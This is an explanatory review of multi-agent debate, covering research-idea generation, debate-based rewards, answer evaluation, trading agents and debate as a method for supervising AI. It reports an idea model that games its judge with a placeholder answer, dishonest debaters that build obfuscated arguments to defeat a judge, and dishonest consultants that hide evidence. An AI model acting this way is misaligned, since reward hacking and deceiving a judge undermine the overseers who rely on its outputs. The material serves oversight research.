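Denario, a research assistant for scientists, uses a simpler arrangement with two agents, idea_maker and idea_hater (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025, *The Denario project*). In the fast mode, the maker reads a description of a dataset and proposes a project. The hater criticises the project's feasibility, scientific value and relevance to the data, and the maker improves or replaces it. After three such exchanges, the maker writes the final version. The process takes about 15 seconds.

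In the slower mode, the maker proposes five ideas and the hater criticises them all. The maker then improves the best two, receives another critique, and chooses one. This takes about four minutes and costs about a dollar. By default, this mode runs the maker on GPT-4o and the hater on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the hater does not share all of the maker's blind spots.

Denario has a critic, the hater, but no judge. The maker, whose idea the hater criticizes, decides which objections to accept. If the hater pointed out the south clinic's evening hours, the maker could keep its plan unchanged, and no third agent would notice. The maker could also abandon a sound plan because of a bad objection. A judge could check for both mistakes, but would require at least one more model call.

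Experts in several sciences scored papers that Denario produced from start to finish. Those scores also depend on the agents that wrote the code, ran the analysis and drafted the text, so they do not isolate the effect of the hater. In another part of the system, one agent drafts a plan of work and another reviews it. The developers usually allow only one round of review, because with more rounds the plans often became too complicated and less effective.

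### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, uses debate to rank hypotheses as well as to write them. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a reflection agent that reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, and a ranking agent that runs an "idea tournament". In each match, the ranking agent compares two hypotheses, sometimes through a simulated scientific debate. Other agents then combine and refine the leading hypotheses, which can enter the tournament again. The system also summarises why hypotheses won or lost and passes the summary to the agents that write new ones.

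The results feed into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser was rated higher. In chess, a player rated R₁ has an expected score against a player rated R₂ of 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)), so a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. Ratings let the system order many hypotheses without comparing every pair.

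A single match resembles a pro and con debate, but it compares two rival hypotheses instead of a claim and its denial. The ranking agent handles both the debate and the verdict, whereas a strict design leaves the verdict to a separate judge. A systematic error in how the agent picks winners would do more damage than one wrong verdict, because later hypotheses build on the winners.

Google Research treats the Elo rating as the measure that drives the system's self-improvement, so it checked the rating against questions with known answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, answers with higher ratings were more likely to be correct. This is evidence that the ratings track quality on such questions, but it does not show that simulated debates rank ideas better than plain comparisons would. Ratings of untested hypotheses can't be checked this way because there is no known answer.

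### Debate as a training signal

Debate can also train the model that writes the ideas, so that it no longer needs a debate each time. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way. They extracted research questions from published machine-learning papers and had the model propose a method for answering each one. A panel of agents then compared each proposal with the original paper's abstract. The reward was 1 if the core method matched and 0 otherwise.

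The researchers chose this task because language models recognise similarity more reliably than novelty. The published abstract serves as an answer key, which most debates about ideas lack, but an excellent idea gets no credit if it differs from the one in the paper.

In one case of judge hacking, the idea model learned during training to earn reward by exploiting the judge's error instead of proposing a good method. It wrote a placeholder, roughly "the answer part", where the idea should have been. The judge could see the real abstract, so it filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that this matched the abstract, and gave the reward.

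The final panel has two analysts and an evaluator, all running on the same model. The analysts break the proposal and the abstract into their main components, compare them and respond to each other. Neither analyst is assigned a side, and either may change its position. In one exchange, an analyst first judged that a proposal should be rejected because it omitted several details. The other argued that the details were not part of the core method, and the first analyst changed its verdict. The evaluator then read the exchange and set the reward.

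The researchers tested different panels on 177 proposals that seven experts had labelled as matching or not. Precision is the share of approved proposals that matched, and recall is the share of matching proposals that the panel approved.

| Panel | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.300 |
| Three analysts and an evaluator | 0.962 | 0.372 |
| Moderator, analyst and evaluator | 0.897 | 0.322 |
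| Analyst, critic and evaluator | 0.977 | 0.205 |
| Moderator, analyst and critic, with no evaluator | 1.00 | 0.033 |

A judge that decided in a single call had a precision of 0.85, so 15% of its rewards went to proposals that did not match. Because false rewards encourage judge hacking, Salimi and colleagues chose the panel with perfect precision, even though it rejects 70% of matching proposals.

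The perfect precision rests on few approvals. At a recall of 0.300, the panel approved at most 53 of the 177 proposals in a run, and even 53 approvals without an error are compatible with a true error rate of about 5%. The researchers also used the same 177 proposals to compare designs and refine the instructions, so the winning panel may partly fit that set. A stricter single judge might also have gained precision by approving fewer proposals, so a test of whether the discussion helps would have to compare the two methods at the same recall.

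Experts scored the models' proposals for 30 open research questions from doctoral students. The trained model scored higher than the untrained model for novelty (3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.83) and expected effectiveness (3.38, compared with 2.93), but lower for feasibility (3.13, compared with 3.29). The trained model also had the advantage of choosing among ten of its own proposals. None of the systems compared had learned from a single judge's verdicts, so the experts' scores do not show how much the panel improved on a simpler reward.

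### Assigned and sincere dissent in human groups

Psychologists and management researchers studied assigned opposition in human groups long before language models existed. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared three procedures for making strategic business decisions. In devil's advocacy, part of the group attacks the proposed plan and its assumptions without offering a plan of its own. In dialectical inquiry, part of the group argues for a rival plan based on opposing assumptions. In the consensus procedure, members discuss the problem until they agree.

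Both forms of opposition led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were happier and more willing to accept the group's decision. Morale still matters when the debaters are software agents, which have none, because staff have to carry out the decision.

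Denario's idea_hater is closer to a devil's advocate, because its main job is to find fault. The negative debater in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking* is closer to dialectical inquiry, because it gives its own answer. If the human result also holds for AI agents, an opponent should have to propose an alternative. The con agent in the clinic debate did this when it suggested choosing patients at random, which gave the judge a better option than just rejecting the plan.

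*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) gives a reason for caution about assigned roles. It compared groups with a sincere dissenter to groups in which someone played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent stimulated the other members' thinking more than any of three versions of the assigned role did. A likely explanation is that people discount an objection when they know the speaker had to make it.

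An AI judge may not react the same way, and a language model has no obvious counterpart to sincerity. The closest equivalent is a critic that is free to approve or an analyst that can change its verdict. The experts in InsightAgents disagree partly because they have read different papers. Liu et al. and Ma et al. each tested a version without debate, but neither replaced its assigned critic with one that was free to approve, so Nemeth's question remains open for these systems.

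### Deciding which answer is better

Developers often need to know which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, but asking people is slow and expensive. A single model can choose instead, but it may favour the answer it reads first or the longer one. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024) replace the single model with a courtroom-style debate between AI agents and a separate judge. They presented the system at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026.

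In D3, each answer has its own advocates, instructed to be persuasive rather than impartial. A judge scores their arguments from 1 to 20 on six criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and response to the opponent's points. Five jurors, each with a persona such as a retired ethics professor, a business owner or a social worker, then read the anonymous transcript separately and vote. The judge's scores count towards the verdict only if the vote is tied. The jurors therefore do most of what a judge does in other debates, while the judge acts as a scorekeeper and coach.

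The system has two protocols. In MORE (multi-advocate one-round evaluation), three advocates write separate defences of each answer, and a model merges each set of three into one. The jury votes after a single round. In SAMRE (single-advocate multi-round evaluation), each answer has one advocate, who revises its case after reading the judge's feedback and the opponent's last argument. The debate ends when the gap between the two scores settles, when it reaches a token limit, or after five rounds. Debates last 2.71 rounds on average, and continuing past the stopping point changes the verdict in only 6% of cases.

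The researchers compared D3's verdicts with human preferences on three sets of questions. GPT-4-Turbo played every role. ChatEval is an earlier system in which several agents with different personas discuss the answers.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens per verdict on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 68.0% | 70.3% | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 75.1% | 76.5% | 2,800 |
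| D3, MORE | 85.1% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 3,050 |
| D3, SAMRE | 86.3% | 83.5% | 85.2% | 4,650 |

MORE used about 3.6 times as many tokens as the single judge, and SAMRE about 5.5 times as many. The extra rounds of SAMRE added little more than one percentage point. The count for MORE seems low if it includes what the models read. Five jurors who each read two answers of 300 tokens would use 3,000 tokens before reading any arguments.

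The gain over a single judge is substantial, but a further test suggests most of it comes from the jury. Harrasse and colleagues varied the number of jurors and their personas on MT-Bench, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers.

| Jury | Agreement with people | Same verdict after swapping the order |
|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% |
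| One juror, with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors, with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

One juror without a persona agreed with people exactly as often as the plain single judge. Either that juror read the advocates' arguments and they made no difference, or it read only the two answers and the table doesn't test the arguments. In both cases, the measured improvement comes from adding four jurors (8.8 percentage points) and giving them personas (another 3.8). The results lack a comparison with a jury of five that votes on the two answers without reading any advocate's arguments.

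Results with a weaker model were also more modest. When Llama-3-70B was the evaluator on 100 MT-Bench questions, MORE agreed with people 73.9% of the time, compared with 73.1% for ChatEval and 68.3% for a single judge.

The paper also gives a mathematical argument for using several advocates. Suppose the judge scores each defence and keeps the highest score for each answer. The paper's theorem states that, if the better answer tends to score higher, using several advocates increases the expected gap between the two answers' scores. The proof also assumes that the better answer gains at least as much from extra attempts as the worse one.

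That assumption can fail. Suppose every defence of the better answer scores 80, while a defence of the worse answer scores 40 or 80 with equal chance. With one advocate per answer, the expected gap is 80 − 60 = 20 points. With three advocates, the worse answer's best score is 80 unless all three defences score 40, which happens one time in eight. Its expected best score is (1/8 × 40) + (7/8 × 80) = 75, so the gap shrinks to five points. Extra advocates can help the worse answer more because its best score has more room to rise. In practice, D3 merges the three defences instead of keeping the best, so the theorem does not describe the tested system exactly.

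According to another theorem, the gap in scores settles on the true difference between the answers over repeated rounds of debate. However, the theorem assumes that the expected gap approaches the true difference, which is the point in dispute. The judge's instructions in SAMRE give some reason for doubt, because they tell the judge to give feedback that will make the two scores diverge in later rounds. This could exaggerate a small difference between two nearly equal answers.

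### Investment decisions

Trading systems have used the arrangement to set what investors call a bull, who expects a share to rise, against a bear, who expects it to fall. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of agents modelled on a trading firm. Analyst agents first collect information on prices, company finances, news and opinion on social media. A bullish researcher then argues for investing, and a bearish researcher points out the risks. After a set number of rounds, a facilitator reads the exchange and selects the stronger view.

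This part of the system is close to the strict form, but the facilitator's verdict is not the final decision. A trader agent uses the verdict to propose a trade, three more agents discuss the risk from bold, neutral and cautious positions, and a fund manager agent approves or rejects the proposal. These later agents may therefore catch an error by the facilitator, but they may also overrule a good verdict.

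The researchers simulated trading in shares of large technology companies during the first three months of 2024. The system earned more than buying and holding the shares, and more than several traditional trading rules. None of these alternatives uses a language model, so the result cannot show whether a bull and a bear do better than one agent that reads the same information.

Profits are also a slow way to test a debate. A share may rise for reasons that neither side mentioned, making the facilitator look right by luck. If the facilitator predicted a share's direction correctly 55% of the time, researchers would need about 780 independent predictions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that record from coin tosses at the usual 5% threshold. Three months contain only about 60 trading days, and shares in large technology companies tend to move together, so predictions about them are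 not fully independent.

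## The view that opposing advocates help a weaker judge find the truth

People who want to supervise AI with debate need it to lead the judge to the right verdict on a question the judge could not have answered alone, not just to produce output that readers like. Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that opposing advocates can achieve this because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false account consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent only has to find one flaw in it. If that is true, an agent trained to win debates does best by telling the truth, and the judge can reward honesty without already knowing the answer.

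Irving and colleagues present this view as a claim to test, which may hold for some subjects and judges but not others. Their game differs from a trial or a debating contest. Neither agent has to lie, because both may give the same answer. An agent can also win by exposing a single flaw in the opponent's case, even if it leaves the opponent's other points unanswered. Human debaters lose marks for leaving points unanswered, but letting one flaw decide the game allows a short debate to settle a long argument.

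### How a debate narrows a large claim

Suppose a proposer claims that patients missed 212 of a clinic's last 1,024 appointments, when the true number is 205. The judge can look up any single appointment but doesn't have time to check them all. A critic who has counted the records says the figure is wrong.

The proposer must now say how many patients missed appointments in the first 512 and in the last 512, and the two figures must add up to 212. At least one must be false, because the true figures add up to 205. If the proposer says 104 and 108, and the true figures are 104 and 101, the critic picks the second half. The proposer then has to divide the 108 in the same way. After ten divisions, a single appointment is left, and the judge looks it up and finds that the proposer's claim about it is false. The judge has checked ten additions and one record, and a list of a million appointments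 would take only 20 divisions. A proposer who gave the true total at the start could give true figures at every division, and the critic would have no false figure to pick.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count the prime numbers below a very large number. The judge only adds, subtracts and, at the end, tests whether one number is prime.

They also give an example without arithmetic, in which two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One agent recommends Alaska, and the other answers that Bali is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller has to decide only whether that last statement settles the matter. The debate never covers beaches, prices or the many other differences between the two places, because each agent picks the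 point it thinks will decide the question. If the first agent switched to Hawaii during the debate, it would lose, since switching concedes that Alaska was not the best answer.

### The theorem about PSPACE

Irving and colleagues support the claim with a theorem from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A computer could check every possible game one at a time, reusing the same memory, but this would take an astronomical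 amount of time.

According to the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which debate gives the right answer if both agents play optimally and the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question. The table shows how each added statement extends what the judge can settle, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements before the verdict | The answer is yes if | Set of questions |
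|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) accepts | P: the judge can answer alone |
| One | ∃x such that H(q, x) accepts | NP: the judge can check an answer once somebody supplies it |
| Two | ∃x such that ∀y, H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P: the answer has to survive any single reply |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) accepts | PSPACE |

The proof relies on an older result that every problem in PSPACE can be written in the form shown in the last row. The proposer chooses the statements marked ∃, and the critic chooses those marked ∀. If the answer is yes, the proposer has a good choice at every turn, whatever the critic does. If the answer is no, the critic always has a refutation. The judge reads only one path through the enormous tree of possible debates, but strong opponents would have left that path if either had a better one.

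The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a mistake.
- The judge applies H without error, whereas people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe.
- Nobody can forge the evidence that the debaters show the judge. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.
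- Training finds the optimal way to play. The theorem describes the finished game and not how agents learn it.

Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to handle all of PSPACE. They take it to show that a judge can supervise work beyond what the judge could do alone.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues trained the image-recognition judge on four or six randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke, then left it unchanged. The honest agent argued for the true digit and the liar for another. Each agent chose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them, and the judge decided which of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels.

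The debaters were search programs, not trained models. Before each move, the search tried out 10,000 ways the game might continue and used the judge to predict who would win. This brought both sides close to the best possible play against that judge.

| Pixels shown | Judge accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar may change its digit | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
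| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

For each picture, Irving and colleagues had the honest agent play against all nine possible lies, and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. This helps offset the advantage the judge has in the last column, where it picks between two digits instead of ten. Making the liar commit to one digit mattered a great deal, because otherwise the liar could wait to see which pixels the honest agent revealed and then choose the wrong digit that fitted them best. The honest agent also did slightly better when it spoke second. With six pixels and a committed liar, it won 90.4% of games when it went second, compared with 87.4% when it went first.

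Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. A liar could easily make a 5 look like an 8, for instance. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because the rules let agents reveal only inked pixels. An honest agent therefore could not disprove an 8 by pointing to blank paper where an 8 would have ink. The honest agent had an advantage in this game only when it could show the evidence that refuted the lie.

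### Obfuscated arguments

In the example of the missed appointments, the critic wins because it has counted the records and can identify which half of each claim is false. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate with Christiano, described a harder case in 2020, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

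*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with prime numbers. Take a number x that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that x is not prime without finding either factor, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors. A dishonest proposer claims that x is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic has run the fast test, so it knows that at least one claim is false, but it cannot tell which. If it picks a range at random, the proposer divides that range into ten smaller ones.

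If only one range in ten contains a factor at each step, a critic who guesses through ten steps has one chance in ten billion of ending at the false claim. In nearly every debate, the judge will check a true final claim and side with the liar. The theorem about PSPACE avoids this problem only because it assumes that the critic has unlimited computing power and can find the factor.

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation arose without prompting in the experiments that Barnes described, and they think training could push debaters towards it in some settings. Obfuscation contradicts the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because an obfuscated lie is easy to tell and practically impossible to refute.

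### Doubly-efficient debate

In the earliest of three theoretical replies, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the proposer writes out its whole argument. The paper assumes that it can do this in steps small enough for a careful person to check. The critic looks for a faulty step, and the judge examines only the disputed part. The debate is called doubly efficient because honest debating takes a practical amount of computation and judging takes far less.

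The three researchers prove that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed stays constant, however long the argument is. In their example, a person training a model to draft contracts would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract, whether it had ten pages or a thousand. They also extend the result to judges who do not always give the same answer to the same question, and they wrote a proof of that version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

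The written record prevents the trick with the prime number. To show that x is prime by ruling out factors, the proposer would have to write down a division for every possible factor, and it could never finish. Any argument the proposer can finish writing is short enough for the critic to check every step.

Doubly-efficient debate requires the proposer to write out every step before the critic raises any objection, whereas in the halving debate about appointments the proposer gives details only for the part in dispute. For a piece of software, the proposer would have to document how every line works. The guarantee also covers only problems for which a full, checkable explanation exists and is short enough to write. It therefore doesn't help a model that can recognise a right answer but cannot explain every step of the reasoning behind it.

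### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol keeps the efficiency of halving and changes what the critic has to do. The critic, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. It only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The proposer, now called the prover, has to show that those estimates are wrong. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
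2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses by the same measure.
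5. The prover chooses the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and steps 2 to 5 repeat with higher stakes.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the estimator's last probability is compared with that verdict.

Suppose again that exactly one of ten ranges contains a factor of x, but neither side has any idea which. The estimator says that x is certainly not prime, that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim therefore has a 90% chance of being true. These answers are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. It then picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is (0.9 × 0.1) − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0. The estimator wins without knowing which subclaim is false, because the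 prover doesn't know either.

A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a true argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, the estimator can again say that exactly one is false. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points wrong about each subclaim, so the honest prover can point to only a small error in any of them. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable, in which small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, so a lower ρ means a more robust argument.

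If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supportive ones, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, a prover that answers correctly and can divide its argument into stable parts, each of which it can also answer, earns at least a known minimum on average, whatever the estimator does. Second, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low while using only moderately more computing power than the prover. The second guarantee does not require stability. The protocol errs toward caution by rejecting true arguments that are unstable. These would include many mathematical proofs, because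 one wrong step can ruin them. The researchers suggest using computer-checkable proofs for such parts of an argument.

The estimator's workload limits how many subclaims the prover can split a claim into at each step. With q subclaims per step, the bound on that workload includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one, which is enough to reward honest agents in training but less reassuring for a single important decision.

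The paper originally defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, three of its six authors, found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

### A protocol based on spot checks

The same three researchers, with Brown-Cohen, then found a simpler method. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same stable arguments but replaces the probabilities with spot checks. The proposer divides its claim into subclaims and marks each one true or false. Both sides have agreed beforehand how the subclaims determine the conclusion, for example by majority. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure. The proposer must defend that subclaim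 in the same way, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one.

Suppose the proposer claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support some statistical method, and marks 66 of them as supportive. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the method, so at least 17 of the 66 marks are false. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false mark. If the proposer had marked only 50 papers as supportive, a single false mark could make the claim false, and the critic's chance of finding it would be one in 50. The critic could then object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error. Obfuscation does not defeat this strategy because the critic never has to know which mark is false.

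Li and colleagues call the relevant quantity fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the stability number ρ. The best spot check finds a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, so over d levels the critic catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least a 1 in 64 chance per debate. An honest proposer never loses, so a single loss proves that the proposer lied, and about 190 repetitions would catch a liar 95% of the time. By comparison, if every claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything across three levels would take 99³ judgements, or nearly a million.

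This protocol's guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for every individual question. Honest play is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. These results require a proposer that can answer every subclaim it might have to defend and can divide the argument so that ρ stays low at every step.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method that can only ask the judge questions can do much better. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d judgements, or about 58 in the example where ρ^d is 64. The protocol is "instance-optimal" because this limit applies to every argument, not only the hardest ones. Reaching verdicts on sensitive arguments with few judgements will therefore require some further assumption about how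 human judgement works.

A second debater may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives an efficient method of checking with a single prover and no opponent. According to Li and colleagues, the method works when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the judgements were wrong, or when the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern.

### What happens when the judge makes mistakes

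In all three replies, the judge's answer to the final small question counts as the truth. In the spot-check protocol, if the judge got even 1% of these questions wrong, an honest proposer would get through 190 debates without a loss only about 15% of the time. The judge could tolerate a few losses, but a dishonest proposer may lose as few as one debate in 64 (1.6%), and telling that rate apart from an honest proposer's 1% would take many more debates.

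*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines a related weakness. Earlier theory assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides, but in training they have to learn this from the verdicts. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which the best learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner's mistakes grow in proportion to d × k. In ordinary learning from examples, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes in the long run. They also describe problems that two cooperating debaters would learn after a fixed number of mistakes but opposing debaters can never learn. These specially constructed cases show that a winning honest strategy can exist without the debaters ever finding it, but they do not show how often such problems would arise in real training.

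### Early experiments with people

These protocols have the judge follow one claim down to a single checkable step. In most experiments with people and language models, the judge instead reads a whole exchange of arguments, so the results neither confirm nor refute the theorems.

The early results were poor. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. For each question, professional writers argued for a right and a wrong answer, in up to 500 characters each, and picked short passages from the story as evidence. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the passages, and some saw the arguments as well. The passages made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.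 A quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had worked separately, so neither side had answered the other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a counter-argument to each side. The judges were the 16 best performers from a pilot group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. Judges who saw the story and the selected passages chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time. With the arguments and counter-arguments as well, the figures were 72.2% and 20.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The arguments also showed no benefit when judges were more strongly encouraged to decline if unsure.

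These judges could briefly consult the story themselves, so the writers had only a small advantage over them. The comparison was also a hard test for the arguments, because the judges who didn't see them still had the passages the writers had selected. The two experiments therefore show that written arguments added nothing to well-chosen evidence, not that judges are better off without help.

### Debates about a hidden text

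Michael and colleagues made the information gap much larger by never showing the judge the story. The judge first gave the probability that each answer was right. The two advocates wrote opening statements at the same time, then took turns. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the system marked as genuine. The judge could comment or ask questions, and decided when to stop. The judge received a small penalty for each extra round, and a far larger penalty for a confident wrong answer than for a hesitant one.

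| Advocates | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The experiment had no separate condition in which judges saw no arguments, but the judges started out close to guessing. Their 84% accuracy is not far below the researchers' estimated maximum of 92.5% for these questions, some of which were ambiguous. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

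The difference between 84% and 74% is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). It comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the researchers added the consultancies only after several months of collecting debates. They ran checks to make sure this had not distorted the result, but a difference of this size still needed confirmation.

The judges' mistakes give a clearer reason for optimism. In 46% of wrong verdicts in debates, the honest advocate had failed to use important evidence from the story, a mistake better advocates would make less often. In 52% of wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and better consultants would hide it more effectively. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to become more reliable as AI improves, and consultancy less reliable. Judges also contributed to some of the errors. In a quarter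 of the wrong debate verdicts, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

Khan and colleagues confirmed this in 2024 with language models as the advocates. They used the same kind of questions and included a condition in which the judge saw only the question and the two answers.

| Judge | No argument | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
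| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both kinds of judge, compared with no argument. An AI judge that could read the story reached 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap between judging with no argument and judging with the text. The human figures come from 21 people who each judged 47 questions after weeks of practice. They were at least 75% sure of their verdicts on about two-thirds of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

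Michael and colleagues had found no benefit from debate with GPT-4 as the advocate, perhaps because it argued poorly. It often repeated quotations, and as a consultant it lied so unconvincingly that judges answered correctly more often when it was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%). Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and gave it much more help, including selecting the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

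### More persuasive advocates

Khan and colleagues found that, in debate, selecting the most persuasive draft helped the judge find the truth. They measured persuasiveness by having an advocate argue for each of the two answers in turn and counting how often the judge chose the answer it argued for. This measure does not require anyone to know which answer is right.

The researchers built 20 advocates from four language models by varying how many drafts each advocate wrote and whether it revised them after criticism. The advocates debated one another in a tournament and received Elo ratings. Every model was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for advocates with higher ratings. The researchers then had each advocate debate a copy of itself on new questions. The judge chose the right answer more often when the advocates had higher ratings. The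 same pattern appeared with judges that had played no part in selecting the drafts.

In consultancy, where a consultant argues without an opponent, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Selection helped consultants most when they argued for the wrong answer.

Supporters of debate most needed this result because, if winning debates goes together with helping the judge, developers can reward advocates for winning, even on questions to which nobody knows the answer. Khan and colleagues call it only weak evidence that the best possible debating reveals the truth. Choosing among 16 drafts optimizes advocates for winning much less strongly than training does, although *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later found a similar trend in advocates trained to win. The models also often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, so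 the advantage of truth may come partly from their earlier training in honesty.

### How much of the gain comes from quotations

The judge in both successful experiments knew which quotations were genuine, so some of the gain may come from the reliable quotations rather than from the debate between the advocates.

Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as both advocate and judge. When advocates could argue but not quote, the judge's accuracy fell, because those defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. When they could quote but not argue, accuracy was much higher than when they could do both, so the arguments helped the wrong side on balance. Parrish and colleagues likewise found in 2022 that selected passages helped judges but arguments did not. In Khan's study, AI judges were also most accurate after one or two rounds, and the first round contains no replies.

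However, quotations do not help much when only one side chooses them. In the experiment with human advocates, consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters combined (402 characters versus 362), yet judges were ten percentage points less accurate than in debate. Dishonest consultants left out the passages that mattered, which an opponent in a debate has every reason to supply. Opposition thus seems to help mainly by showing the judge the evidence for both answers, and less through the quality of the arguments.

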